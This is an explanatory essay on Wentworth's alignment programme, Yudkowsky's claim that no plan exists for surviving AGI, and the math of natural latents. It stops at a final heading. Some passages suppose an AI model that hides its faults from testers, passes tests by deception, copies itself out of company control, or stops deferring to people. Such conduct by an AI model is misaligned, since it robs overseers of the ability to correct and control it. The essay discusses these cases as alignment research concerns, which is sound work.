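# John Wentworth's "The Plan – 2022 Update" and Yudkowsky's claim that there is no plan for surviving AGI

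## The claim that there is no plan, and what would count as one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI at least as capable as humans across most intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky has worked on alignment since about 2001, mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that he co-founded. He has become very pessimistic over the years, and expects the first sufficiently powerful AGI to kill everyone on Earth if the present course continues. He gives his reasons in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of forty-three points from June 2022, subtitled "A List of Lethalities". Most of the points are technical, but item 42, or Lethality 42, is a complaint about people and opens with "There's no plan."

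In December 2022 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, published "The Plan – 2022 Update". The Plan is his name for a research programme he first wrote up in 2021 and has updated each year. He wants to understand which concepts different minds share, use that understanding to read an AI's internals, and then point the AI's own search at a good goal. "The Plan – 2022 Update" does not cite Yudkowsky's list, and the programme is older than the list, so treating the update as an answer to Lethality 42 is an interpretation. But the update is a public document with "plan" in its title, on the problem for which Yudkowsky had said nobody had a plan, so it is fair to ask how far it counts as one.

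### What Yudkowsky asks for

In Lethality 42, Yudkowsky writes that worlds where humanity survives the arrival of AGI have, by our stage of development, had a plan for decades, and that this plan is written down and not secret. He says our world has no candidate plan that he could not immediately refute by pointing at the "giant visible gaping holes" in it. According to him, most organisations have no plan because it has not occurred to them that they need one, and only a few understand even that a pretend plan would make them look better.

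Some of these claims could be true while others are false. A world might survive without any plan, and every plan in ours might still be full of holes. If a laboratory published a plan, that would count against what Yudkowsky says about organisations, even if the plan were hopeless.

In item 43, Yudkowsky adds that the key people in a surviving world look for the flaws in their own plans, rather than treating it as their job to propose solutions and somebody else's job to prove them wrong. If someone raises a lethal problem that might turn up later, they answer with a solution or a reason why the problem should not arise, never with a shrug and a promise to wait for experimental evidence. He writes that many of those better worlds die anyway, because the problem is hard.

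The strictness comes from item 3, on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try. At some point people will run an AI that is capable of killing everyone if its goals are wrong. They can learn from weaker systems before that, but they cannot learn from this failure because nobody will be left. With unlimited retries, he thinks, humanity would take about a hundred years to work out which ideas hold up. He even supposes that a textbook from a century ahead, containing all the simple methods that work, would let people build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) in six months. His claim is that there is too little time and no second attempt, not that the problem is impossible.

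His standard for the outcome, however, is very low. He would accept an AGI that carries out one "pivotal" task, meaning a task large enough to stop anyone else from building an unaligned AGI, if the chance of it killing more than a billion people is below fifty per cent. He does not require a plan to deliver perfect values or a mathematical proof of safety.

Yudkowsky never wrote a checklist, but his demands translate into tests that one can put to a particular proposal:

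1. The plan is written down and public.
2. Its steps run all the way from the present to a powerful AGI that leaves survivors.
3. An informed and hostile reader cannot immediately name a hole that sinks it.
4. It does not depend on a second attempt after the first catastrophic failure.
5. The work can finish before somebody builds a dangerous AGI without it.
6. Its makers hunt for its flaws themselves, and meet each lethal problem with a solution or with a reason why it will not arise.

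Two parts of Yudkowsky's claim cannot be used to test a plan's content. The first is his demand for a plan "several decades earlier", which every document from 2022 fails because of its date. The deadline still applies, and Yudkowsky describes it in item 4 of the MIRI list, where he guesses that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The second is his charge against organisations, though it does matter for a lone researcher, whose plan will save nobody if the people building AGI ignore it.

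The test about obvious holes is the awkward one, because in Yudkowsky's text Yudkowsky is the judge. Two competent people can disagree about whether the same gap in a research programme is a fatal flaw or just work still to be done. Which of them is right depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, and that was already in dispute.

### Whether surviving worlds need one

The best known reply came about a week later from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had argued with Yudkowsky for years. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) lists nineteen agreements and twenty-seven disagreements, the latter "mostly stated without argument". In disagreement 26, which is about Lethality 42, Christiano says he does not think surviving worlds have a plan in Yudkowsky's sense, doubts that Yudkowsky has an accurate picture of what successful plans look like in practice, and sees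 no reason to defer to him on it.

Christiano qualifies this apparently flat rejection in agreement 18, where he grants that no current plan for aligning AI is particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration and modification. He says roughly that if alignment proves to be a real problem, people will learn about it and improve their approach as they go. If the problem is severe and arrives quickly, he would much rather start from a plan that looks as though it could work on paper. He and Yudkowsky therefore have similar views of the quality of existing plans, but they disagree about whether the lack of a good one is damning.

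In the discussion that followed, one participant offered the Wright brothers as a counterexample, since they succeeded in flying without anything that would have met Yudkowsky's standard for a plan. The same participant thought the disagreement was more about how detailed a plan must be than about whether it has holes. Whether there is a hole in a plan to keep doing alignment research until the problem is solved, for example, depends on everything else one believes about the problem. Another participant replied that Yudkowsky isn't making a general case for plans. On this reading, he thinks trial and error usually works very well but can't be relied on when the first critical failure is fatal, so a detailed plan is the only option left.

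The answer is sound but limited. The Wrights could damage a glider, repair it and try again, so an analogy from aviation applies only to the part of AI development where failures are similarly recoverable. But that part may be large. Christiano's first disagreement is that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. He points out that researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, and standards for understanding a network's internals that they cannot yet meet. He sees the problem as institutional, because a company can sell a product without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to solve alignment before it builds AGI.

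Christiano also objects that Yudkowsky tends to attack one particular way of carrying out an idea, when future researchers can choose how to carry it out. To show that a research programme will fail, a critic has to argue against the best version anyone might come up with. This is a fair point, and it makes research programmes much harder to refute. It also makes them less like plans, because a critic can find very little to argue against in a document that leaves all the hard choices for later.

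In the same discussion, another commenter on Christiano's side conceded that there was no plan that had an acceptably high chance of working and also held up under mildly pessimistic assumptions. The commenter expected that if alignment is hard, what people end up doing will not closely follow any existing plan, whether or not they succeed.

Later in 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated every item on Yudkowsky's list from agree to disagree. They published the anonymized answers as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Lethality 42 was among the four items with the most disagreement. The group explained that the kind of plan they thought Yudkowsky had in mind did not seem necessary for a world to survive. One respondent disagreed because, depending on what "plan" means, either there is a plan or many surviving worlds lack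 one. Another was unsure because they did not know how "overdetermined" the building of dangerous AGI is, meaning how many separate pressures push towards it.

Eight people from one laboratory is a small sample, and theirs was one of the organisations Yudkowsky was complaining about. The wording is a bigger problem. Some respondents worked from Yudkowsky's text and others from one-sentence summaries. The summary of Lethality 42 was that surviving worlds probably have a plan by this point, which left out the claim that every existing candidate has gaping holes. The summary of item 43, which was among the most controversial items, was that not enough people have noticed or understood the risks, and it didn't mention planners looking for their own mistakes. So the survey is evidence against the claim that surviving worlds have a plan by this point, but it provides almost no evidence about whether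 any actual plan was sound.

The same respondents agreed much more with the premise behind the demand. All the comments they published on the first critical try begin with "mostly agree", though two of them call the point misleading and refer to Christiano's first disagreement. The organiser later guessed, without rerunning the survey, that the spread of opinion was unchanged or had moved somewhat further from Yudkowsky.

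### Whether the laboratories have one

Yudkowsky later returned to the subject more gently. After OpenAI published a blog post on its approach to alignment research, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote up a message on behalf of his colleagues Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's approach, which they described as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, but they strongly supported its decision to state its plan and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had any plan, not even a secret or bad one.

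Their reasons for wanting plans are more modest than anything in Lethality 42. Writing a plan forces a project to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice that two of them conflict or that news has made one outdated. Nobody should expect events to follow the plan, and it may branch where there is real uncertainty or leave sensitive parts vague. OpenAI had a plan by this modest standard, though only another flawed candidate by that of Lethality 42. Christiano's agreement 18 is close to the modest standard, and much of the disagreement over whether "there is a plan" comes from switching between the two.

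In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a much longer paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Fortune (2025) reported that it ran to 145 pages, that the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg co-wrote it, and that it did not specifically explain how AGI might lead to human extinction. Most of the paper is about measures that laboratories should take. It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model itself to be aligned, partly through "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work that they could not judge unaided. The second is to surround the model with monitoring and access controls, to limit the damage if the training fails.

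Readers who worry a lot about AI gave the company credit for this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival laboratory Anthropic, commended its honesty about misalignment and wrote in *Import AI 407* (Clark, 2025) that he was perplexed that such statements from the industry did not draw more attention. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that writing a plan down and sharing it is much better than keeping it private, which is still much better than having no formal plan. At least two of the leading developers have put a long-term approach to alignment in writing since Yudkowsky wrote Lethality 42, so the part about organisations has held up least well.

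Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, avoids calling the company's paper a plan. He thinks people in AI safety have given the word a meaning that makes it useless, and he cites Christiano's disagreement 26. One critic had told him that a plan, as opposed to an approach, must cover the major contingencies. The critic's example was the paper's section on amplified oversight, which has no estimate of how likely that research is to fail and nothing on what the company, or anyone else, should do if it does. The critic also asked whether it would be too late by then to aim for a pause in AI development. Shah replied that plans outside AI safety do not usually include such estimates. He doubted that the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, had a long section on what to do if the United Nations became deadlocked.

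The critic checked, and it did not. But the critic answered that everybody in 1946 could see that a deadlock would lead to a nuclear arms race, while nobody outside Google DeepMind can see what would follow the failure of amplified oversight. This seems right, and it strengthens the case for demanding a complete route to survival. A proposal that depends on one piece of uncertain research should cover what happens if that research fails.

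Another critic offered ten-to-one odds that the largest research efforts in history, including the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, had a high-level roadmap quite early on, with the core problems listed and plausible solutions to try. Shah replied that by this standard his company has a plan too, and that it is in the paper. Pressed for his own plan, he described repeatedly forecasting capabilities and risks some way ahead and working out how to address them. He accepts that this has to work the first time when methods developed on AIs that cannot take over are applied to AIs that can. He thinks the gap between those AIs will be much smaller than the gap between today's models and superintelligence. In an interview Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he argued that overseeing superhuman systems and understanding their internals are problems researchers can iterate on now. He added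 that the larger difficulty is getting safety work done within the competing constraints of a frontier AI company.

Shah also rejects the common charge that every laboratory's plan is to have AIs do its alignment work. He compares AI researchers to new hires who help with work that people are already directing. His critics object that the comparison fails if one new hire becomes ten thousand copies, each thinking fifty times faster than everyone else, and some of them do the hiring. If the copies are bad, they will choose more like themselves, and the mistake will spread before anybody notices. Shah answers that human staff also flatter and cheat, that organisations have partial remedies for this, and that the remedies can be much better with AIs. He agrees that present models are not yet capable enough for their good behaviour to be much evidence about future scheming.

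In April 2026 a writer who was not an alignment researcher reassessed *AGI Ruin* item by item. The writer gave no verdict on Lethality 42, feeling unable to judge complaints about a field from outside it. On the technical items the writer mostly sided with Christiano and argued for iteration. The methods that aligned GPT-3 don't need to work on a model from 2026, because each method only has to carry over from one model to the next. One reply was that a small increase in capability could bring a large increase in danger. The danger might stay at zero through many releases and then climb. A laboratory might find nothing wrong with one version in testing, and the next, only slightly more capable, might pass the same tests by deception and copy itself out of the company's control.

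## What the 2022 update proposed and predicted, and what followed

Wentworth doubts that iteration can take alignment very far, however small the step from one model to the next. In the original 2021 version of *The Plan*, he says that no reasonable amount of work on how far a glider flies will get anyone to the moon. People can invent proxy measures of alignment and improve an AI's score on them, but he thinks they understand the problem too poorly to know whether a better score brings them closer to solving it. In the 2023 version, he adds that developers iterate by default, so they will solve whatever iteration can solve. He concludes that anyone who wants to improve humanity's chances has to work on the remaining problems, such as an AI that hides its faults from its testers. Christiano and Shah expect people to learn much more from weaker systems than Wentworth does, so they would expect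 fewer problems to remain.

### The steps

The 2023 version also has the most compact statement of the programme:

1. Resolve the basic confusions about agency (what it is for something to have goals and act on them) and abstraction (how a mind reduces the world to concepts).
2. Use the results to build interpretability that keeps working on new kinds of AI.
3. Look through an AI's internal concepts for a good alignment target.
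4. Retarget the search, which means finding the part of the AI that looks for ways to reach a goal and giving it the chosen target.

Wentworth ends his list with an ellipsis and "Profit!", an old internet joke about plans that are missing a middle step. The list leaves out what the AI then does and how its owners stop someone else from building a dangerous AI.

All four steps have counterparts in the 2022 update of *The Plan*, although Wentworth doesn't set them out in order. He reports on his theory of abstraction, predicts that interpretability will come to depend on such a theory, and treats the choice of target as a research question. He mentions retargeting only as one example of a strategy for reading and writing a network's internal language, and says it makes fairly strong assumptions that researchers could probably relax. The 2021 plan was shorter, going straight from sorting out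 agency to building an AI that learns human values and optimises for them.

Wentworth uses "confusion" to mean that researchers do not know which questions matter most, which approximations are safe, or how to break the problem into parts. Engineers who put a satellite into orbit know all of this, and they can expect the same methods to work for the next satellite. Nobody yet has a general way to tell whether a bacterium is an agent, or whether a trained network contains smaller agents with their own aims. Wentworth wants answers that hold for bacteria, markets, people and AIs alike, because he doesn't expect an answer fitted to one kind of network to still hold after the next change in design.

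This is also how he hopes to cope with having only one critical try. In the 2023 version, he points out that engineers can get a new kind of bridge right the first time because they test the materials separately and have a theory of what happens when they combine them. Someone in 1600 who wanted to build a mile-high tower would have done best to study materials and the strength of beams, and to leave the building until near the end. This is a good argument for having theory, but bridge builders also learned from centuries of collapsed bridges, and nobody knows whether a theory of minds can be as tidy as the theory of beams.

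### A plan as a prediction

*Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, an October 2022 essay by Wentworth, contrasts a student who wants to become a doctor with someone in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier from solid materials instead of vacuum tubes. The student can treat a plan as a list of things to make happen, because the route through college and medical school is well known. In 1940, nobody had built such an amplifier, the existing theories did not work, and surprises were certain. Wentworth would have built quick prototypes, looked for ways to see the fields and charges inside them, and tracked down the cause of every odd result. That work would have been useful on many routes to an amplifier and might have revealed how much depended on very pure silicon.

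He calls a subproblem like this a robust bottleneck, one that people must solve on many routes to success. His stated plan is only his best guess about the route events will take, and he spends his effort on the bottlenecks. The bottleneck he chose for alignment is abstraction. Researchers run into this problem when they try to read an AI's concepts, to pick out the agents in a physical system, or to say what humans value, since people care about trees and other people, not quantum fields.

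This makes the programme resilient but also hard to judge. If his guess about the route proves wrong, Wentworth can change the guess and carry on with the same research, as he did in 2022. Solving a bottleneck that lies on every route would also leave the rest of the work on each route undone. He does offer one outside check. If abstraction is a robust bottleneck, more researchers should run into it as they make progress on their own agendas. In 2022 he thought this was happening, because Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, had arrived at roughly the same problem.

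In a comment on the 2022 update, a reader asked whether Wentworth still meant to work out agency and then train an aligned AGI unilaterally. Wentworth answered that people often make plans for a "we" that is never going to follow them. He said a real plan relies only on what the planner can do alone and what other people will do anyway. He expected the big AI laboratories to follow whatever ideas were popular, rather than become well-run organisations and build an aligned AGI together. If alignment researchers settled on decoding the internal language of networks, he saw a strong chance that the laboratories would too, and he could encourage this by publishing results and training people.

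Wentworth is not building AGI, so his results will matter only if somebody who is building it adopts them. He expected that to happen through a change of fashion in the field. This expectation is realistic about institutions, but it made his forecasts about the field part of the plan.

### What to aim the AI at

The 2022 update mainly changed the alignment target. In 2021 Wentworth aimed at "ambitious value learning", in which an AI learns what humans value and optimises for that. He keeps this as the long-term aim, but for the first superhuman AGI he wants to find out empirically which targets an AI's internal language can naturally express. His candidates include human values, "do what I mean", imitation of humans, and corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown and to help operators fix the AI's errors.

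Until then he had mostly ignored corrigibility. The lists of what a corrigible AI should do looked to him like a "grab-bag of tricks", and MIRI's attempts at a formal definition had conflicted with expected utility maximisation, the standard model of rationality, in which an agent picks the action with the best results on average. He also thought that an AI that learned human values would be somewhat corrigible, because people want an AI they can correct.

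Yudkowsky influenced the update's biggest change by reversing this last point in a conversation with Wentworth. If people value corrigibility, then anyone with the more ambitious goal of pointing an AI at human values must also solve the mathematical problems of expressing corrigibility, so those problems are a robust bottleneck too. Wentworth says this is what he took from the conversation, and it may not be what Yudkowsky meant.

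The argument shows that the two targets require some of the same work. It doesn't show that corrigibility is easier to reach, or even that it is a coherent concept, and Wentworth didn't think it did. But it led him to return to MIRI's old results, which he found unimpressive. The only real barrier he saw in them was "fully updated deference", the problem that an AI that defers to people because it is unsure what they want will stop deferring once it has learned all it can from them. He took this as a sign that the researchers had assumed the wrong form for the AI's goals. He thought there were probably ways around the barrier, though it would block most people's first idea.

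He also found an old passage in which Yudkowsky suggests that corrigibility might have a simple core, which would be the same for aliens building an AI or for an error-prone AI building another AI. One reader thought the reasoning was circular. If corrigibility is not already a natural concept, AIs in general will not use it to control the AIs they build, so there will be no examples for them to learn it from. That would be a serious objection to a proof, but Wentworth treated the passage only as a reason to look into the idea. His daily work stayed the same, because he expected to need an understanding of abstraction whichever target he chose.

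### The forecasts

In 2021 Wentworth gave his programme a better than even chance of working before AGI kills everyone, and guessed that AGI was ten to fifteen years away. In 2022 he disclosed a shorter private estimate of eight years from the end of 2021. He also thought the field was close to a paradigm, meaning a general roadmap and set of tools shared by its researchers. Theorists were converging on abstraction, and he thought interpretability researchers were reaching the same problem through experiments. Many of them had not yet accepted that they needed a mathematical account of the things in the world that a network represents, but he expected them to accept this because their experiments gave them quick feedback.

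| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 50/50 that the programme works in time | Before AGI | Wentworth lowered it to below 50% in December 2024 |
| About three years for the core theory | About the end of 2024 | Missed; he was still looking for the next piece in December 2025 |
| About five years to make the theory work in practice, and eight in total | About the end of 2029 | Open, but behind schedule by his own account |
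| 40% that the field converges on decoding networks' internal language | December 2024 | It did not converge |
| A shared paradigm | About December 2026 | He had largely given up hope of one by December 2024 |
| AGI in ten to fifteen years (median) | 2031 to 2036 | Open; in December 2024 he thought it could be much sooner |

We can infer little about his judgement from the failure of the 40% forecast, since he was predicting that convergence probably would not happen that soon. He had also hedged his forecast of a paradigm, expecting in 2021 at least to have a workable one himself but leaving open whether anyone else would adopt it. A year before the deadline, he did not have one. In his 2025 update, Wentworth describes natural latents, the formal account of natural abstraction that he developed with his collaborator David Lorell, as arguably the first core piece of a future theory. He says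 they now need to find the "next foothold" and do not know what it will look like.

Wentworth had always expected theory and practice to overlap, so the plan could still take eight years in total even if the theory was late. A worse sign is that during 2024 he and Lorell estimated they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. He thought such a gain was plausible because he believed working with Lorell had tripled his productivity.

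Wentworth's practical work has been slow from the start. In 2021 he hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting natural abstractions ready to demonstrate by mid-2022, but this basically did not happen. He had said yes to too many conferences and spent a lot of time training people. In the 2022 update he noted that fast progress in theory and slow progress in practice can be a sign of theory losing touch with reality, though he was not too worried "yet". Around the start of 2024 he and Lorell spent three or four months trying to build an image editor based on their theory. It did not work very well, and he called the project a major mistake because they had learned little from it. When a reader reminded him of his earlier warning, he replied that the gap between theory and practice had been about as hard to cross as he expected.

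The person who selected the 2022 update for promotion on LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth publishes, called it one of the most hopeful things they had read recently, largely because of the convergence he described. LessWrong users later voted on the best posts of 2022. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, the update came 83rd among the 161 posts with a positive score, while *AGI Ruin* came first and Christiano's reply third. Wentworth's essays on retargeting and on plans as predictions ranked higher than his progress report, at 40th and 57th. The votes measure what one community found valuable, not whether the programme will work. A reviewer who rated the update as important praised the practice more than the content, saying that annual reflections by somebody working full-time on an approach they felt optimistic about had been "sorely lacking". *we have promising alignment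 plans with low taxes* includes Wentworth's retargeting idea among its promising plans, where a "tax" is the extra burden of making an AI safe.

### Why the field went elsewhere

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, from December 2024, Wentworth says the hope of a good shared paradigm is "basically dead". He blames "streetlighting", named after the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. In his example, a new researcher called Alice takes on a hard problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical governance. Another, Bob, takes on an easier problem, produces something tangible, and keeps his funding. If this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth also thinks that researchers turn away when they meet the hard part and justify it afterwards. He proposes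 recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

In 2022 Wentworth thought his version of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, saved participants at least three years of working through the usual bad ideas. By 2024 he had decided that nothing replaces years of technical study.

The story about Alice and Bob is plausible, but Wentworth admits that it works equally well if Bob's problem is the right one to work on. He assumes that most current work is misdirected, linking to his arguments elsewhere, and his critics dispute this. One reviewer answered that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS researchers. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth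 had praised, called blanket dismissals silly and defended research on overseeing AIs. Another reviewer found the account of streetlighting insightful, but thought that people can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity.

Using the check he had proposed, Wentworth counted other researchers' convergence on abstraction as evidence that he had picked a robust bottleneck, but when most of the field did not converge on it, he concluded that the field had gone wrong. He may be right, because the check applies only to researchers who are making progress. Still, if agreement was evidence for his choice, the lack of it should count at least a little against it.

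A different paradigm, "pragmatic alignment", did take hold. *What just happened?* traces its rise and argues that it helped the three leading AGI companies push towards AGI in the name of safety. One participant in a discussion of the field estimated that more than half of its talent, weighted by ability, was inside the leading laboratories. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on Wentworth's main subject. In 2022 he had expected the laboratories to follow the field, but if these accounts are right, the laboratories have largely shaped the field instead.

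### How much time is left, and who is doing the work

Wentworth has long held that what he should do now depends little on when AGI will arrive. Until AGI is eighteen to twenty-four months away, he thinks the best use of time is to reduce confusion, since even partial understanding would help with everything else. After that he would "slap something together" from whatever people understand by then. He expects this to take under a year, which leaves the remaining months as a safety margin.

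This only works if somebody notices when the last two years have begun. In December 2022, Wentworth gave a 20 to 30% chance of AGI arriving in about five years. He thought deep learning needed roughly one more advance as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies modern language models, to reach human level. Two years later, he thought that if models like OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, led to AI that could improve itself across the board, that would happen within two or three years. Otherwise, he thought AGI was about ten years away and a slump in AI was likely within a year or so. He leaned towards the slower outcome, without much confidence.

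No slump came. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes growing evidence of acceleration and how people's views changed with it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. The episode's sources, listed by its producer, 80,000 Hours, include data from the research group Epoch AI showing that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. This makes the faster of Wentworth's two possibilities look more likely than it did in 2024. On that path, AI would start to improve itself between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, and by his own rule it is already time to switch to the fallback.

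At the end of 2025, Wentworth still meant to stay with foundational work until very late. He says in the 2025 update that if time is short, people will have to hand some of the research to AIs, but their own understanding will limit what they get back, because they must tell real progress from slop. In the 2023 version, he compares them to the client in a comedy sketch who orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink, and won't listen to the expert who explains the problem. This is a reasonable worry about any laboratory that hopes to automate alignment research, and it also applies to his own programme. AIs might speed up the proofs, which people can check, but they would help less in choosing what to prove things about, and Wentworth says that inexperienced theorists go wrong mainly by using ad hoc definitions.

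Wentworth's own team has grown by about one person. In January 2026 a former manager of MIRI's communications team began working with him full-time on natural abstractions, and at first spent far more time studying than producing new ideas. A few hours of Wentworth's explanations provided about a week of material. The newcomer found that Wentworth had never properly written down many of his ideas, and took on writing them up during the year.

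## Natural abstractions: would an AI share our concepts?

Wentworth wants to read an AI's internals and find concepts there that people recognise. In item 33 of the MIRI list, Yudkowsky says he thinks an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use, and calls it "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He says nobody knows what GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, is thinking, partly because the numbers inside it are opaque. Even if people could see past the numbers, he expects very little of what lies behind them would translate into human thought. If he is right, better tools for reading networks will not make Wentworth's programme work.

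Wentworth is betting on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he split into three parts in 2021. Writing as johnswentworth, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he gave them roughly as follows:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away from it.
2. Convergence: many different kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries.
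3. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

Any of these could be false while the others are true. The world might have good summaries that only some minds use, or AIs might converge on summaries that people have never thought of. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world. He keeps this separate from the internal organisation of minds so that, if minds turn out to mirror that structure, this will be a discovery and not true by definition.

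Yudkowsky accepts part of this. In item 21 he says that there is something like a single answer to what the environment is really like, because reality "hits back" at wrong predictions. He is arguing that nothing similar corrects an AI's goals, but his claim also implies that a powerful AI and a well-informed human will agree on many predictions. It is still disputed whether minds that make the same predictions must also share concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) traces this problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that two theories can agree on everything testable and still have radically different internal structures.

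### The gas in a box

Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a sealed box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer who is slightly unsure of the starting conditions soon knows nothing about where a particular molecule is heading. The collisions leave a few quantities unchanged. Wentworth explains in the 2025 version of *The Plan* that after a short time, the best possible predictions depend only on the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. This is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it is a fact about the gas.

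A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, who had hoped for something similar years earlier, describes the same example as a plateau. Suppose somebody has to predict the velocity of molecule number 57 a long time from now. Learning physics improves their prediction until they are using the energy correctly. After that, extra intelligence doesn't help until they can simulate every molecule exactly, because there is no further concept, no "double-energy", for a slightly smarter mind to discover.

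The gas is a very good example, but it may be too easy a case, because it is in equilibrium and physicists already knew which quantities it conserves. Trees and windows are not in equilibrium, and no law of physics conserves the width of a window. For the hypothesis to hold, everyday concepts must work at least roughly like energy, and most of Wentworth's mathematics is an attempt to define that rough similarity.

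### The mathematics behind the 2022 update

When Wentworth wrote the 2022 update, his best-developed result was the Telephone Theorem, which is about information at a distance and is named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. In a chain of variables where each depends only on the one before, the information that later variables carry about the first can't increase. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Whatever information is left in the limit passes from one link to the next without loss, as energy does in the gas.

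He also hoped to show that natural abstractions give probabilities a "maximum-entropy" form. A maximum-entropy distribution assumes as little as possible beyond the known facts. Physicists use one to predict the velocities of molecules in a gas, taking only the average energy as given. If natural abstractions always led to such distributions, computers could handle the abstractions much more easily. In the 2022 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth announced "a satisfying proof" that they do for Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another, and said that his immediate next step was to implement the algorithms the proof implied.

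The proof was wrong. By March 2023 Wentworth had told three researchers who were reviewing his work about the error, and said he thought there was an 80% chance that the theorem itself was false. So the update's main new theorem, and the route it offered from theory to practice, lasted less than four months. But he told his critics about the error himself, which is the habit Yudkowsky asks for in item 43.

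### What a natural latent is

At the end of 2023 Wentworth and Lorell moved to a different formulation, natural latents. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Anything the parts have in common goes through Λ.
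- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature meets both conditions, to a good approximation, for two well-separated chunks of gas in equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either chunk, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one chunk by examining the molecules in the other.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and somebody who does not know this flips it 1,000 times. If they knew the bias, the first 500 flips would not help them predict the second 500, so the bias mediates between the halves. Each half also gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, perhaps 0.69 from one and 0.71 from the other. The standard error, or typical size of the mistake in each estimate, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), which is about 0.02. A single flip would give almost no information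 about the bias, so the example works only with large enough parts.

No finite number of flips determines the bias exactly, so the redundant quantity is a rounded version of it. If we round to the nearest tenth, 500 flips of this coin will give 0.7 more than 98% of the time. But rounding makes the mediation worse, because someone who knows only that the bias is "about 0.7" can still learn from the first half of the flips whether it is closer to 0.66 or 0.74, which improves their guess about the second half. Real examples nearly always involve some error in one condition or the other, so a useful theory has to tolerate error in both.

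### Why two minds should be able to translate

The central theorem is that any variable that mediates between the parts determines any variable that is redundant across them. Let Λ be a mediator, so that the parts X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is fixed, and let R be a variable you can work out from either part alone. If R could still vary with Λ fixed, you could work out its value from X₁ and so learn something about X₂, which independence rules out. Therefore Λ determines R.

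Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately when there are small errors. In their example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always agree. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has an average of at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of fair, which make up roughly 6% of the possibilities.

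Suppose two minds, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent variable that mediates between the parts. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's determines it, so anyone who could see Bob's latent could in principle work out the value of Alice's, however strange Bob's may be. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information.

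No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, it gives him no further information about X₂. He could also use X₂. For Alice's concept to follow from Bob's in every case, it must therefore follow from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

This answers part of item 33. If an AI predicts a gas as well as people do, and its latents account for everything the chunks have in common, then those latents contain the temperature. However, the theorem only covers what information the latents contain, and Yudkowsky was writing about how an AI thinks. If Bob's latent is X₁, for example, he has memorised every molecule in one chunk. He could calculate the temperature from that, but he may never have done so or used it for anything. So a mind could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still be as alien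 as Yudkowsky expects.

Wentworth and Lorell do give reasons to expect a mind to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a mind that can only pass limited information between its parts should tend to use it. It is also the largest redundant quantity, so a mind that can't rely on any single observation should tend to track it. They offer both arguments as intuitions about what minds will do, not as theorems. They also say that natural latents don't always exist, even approximately.

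### What happened when they tried it

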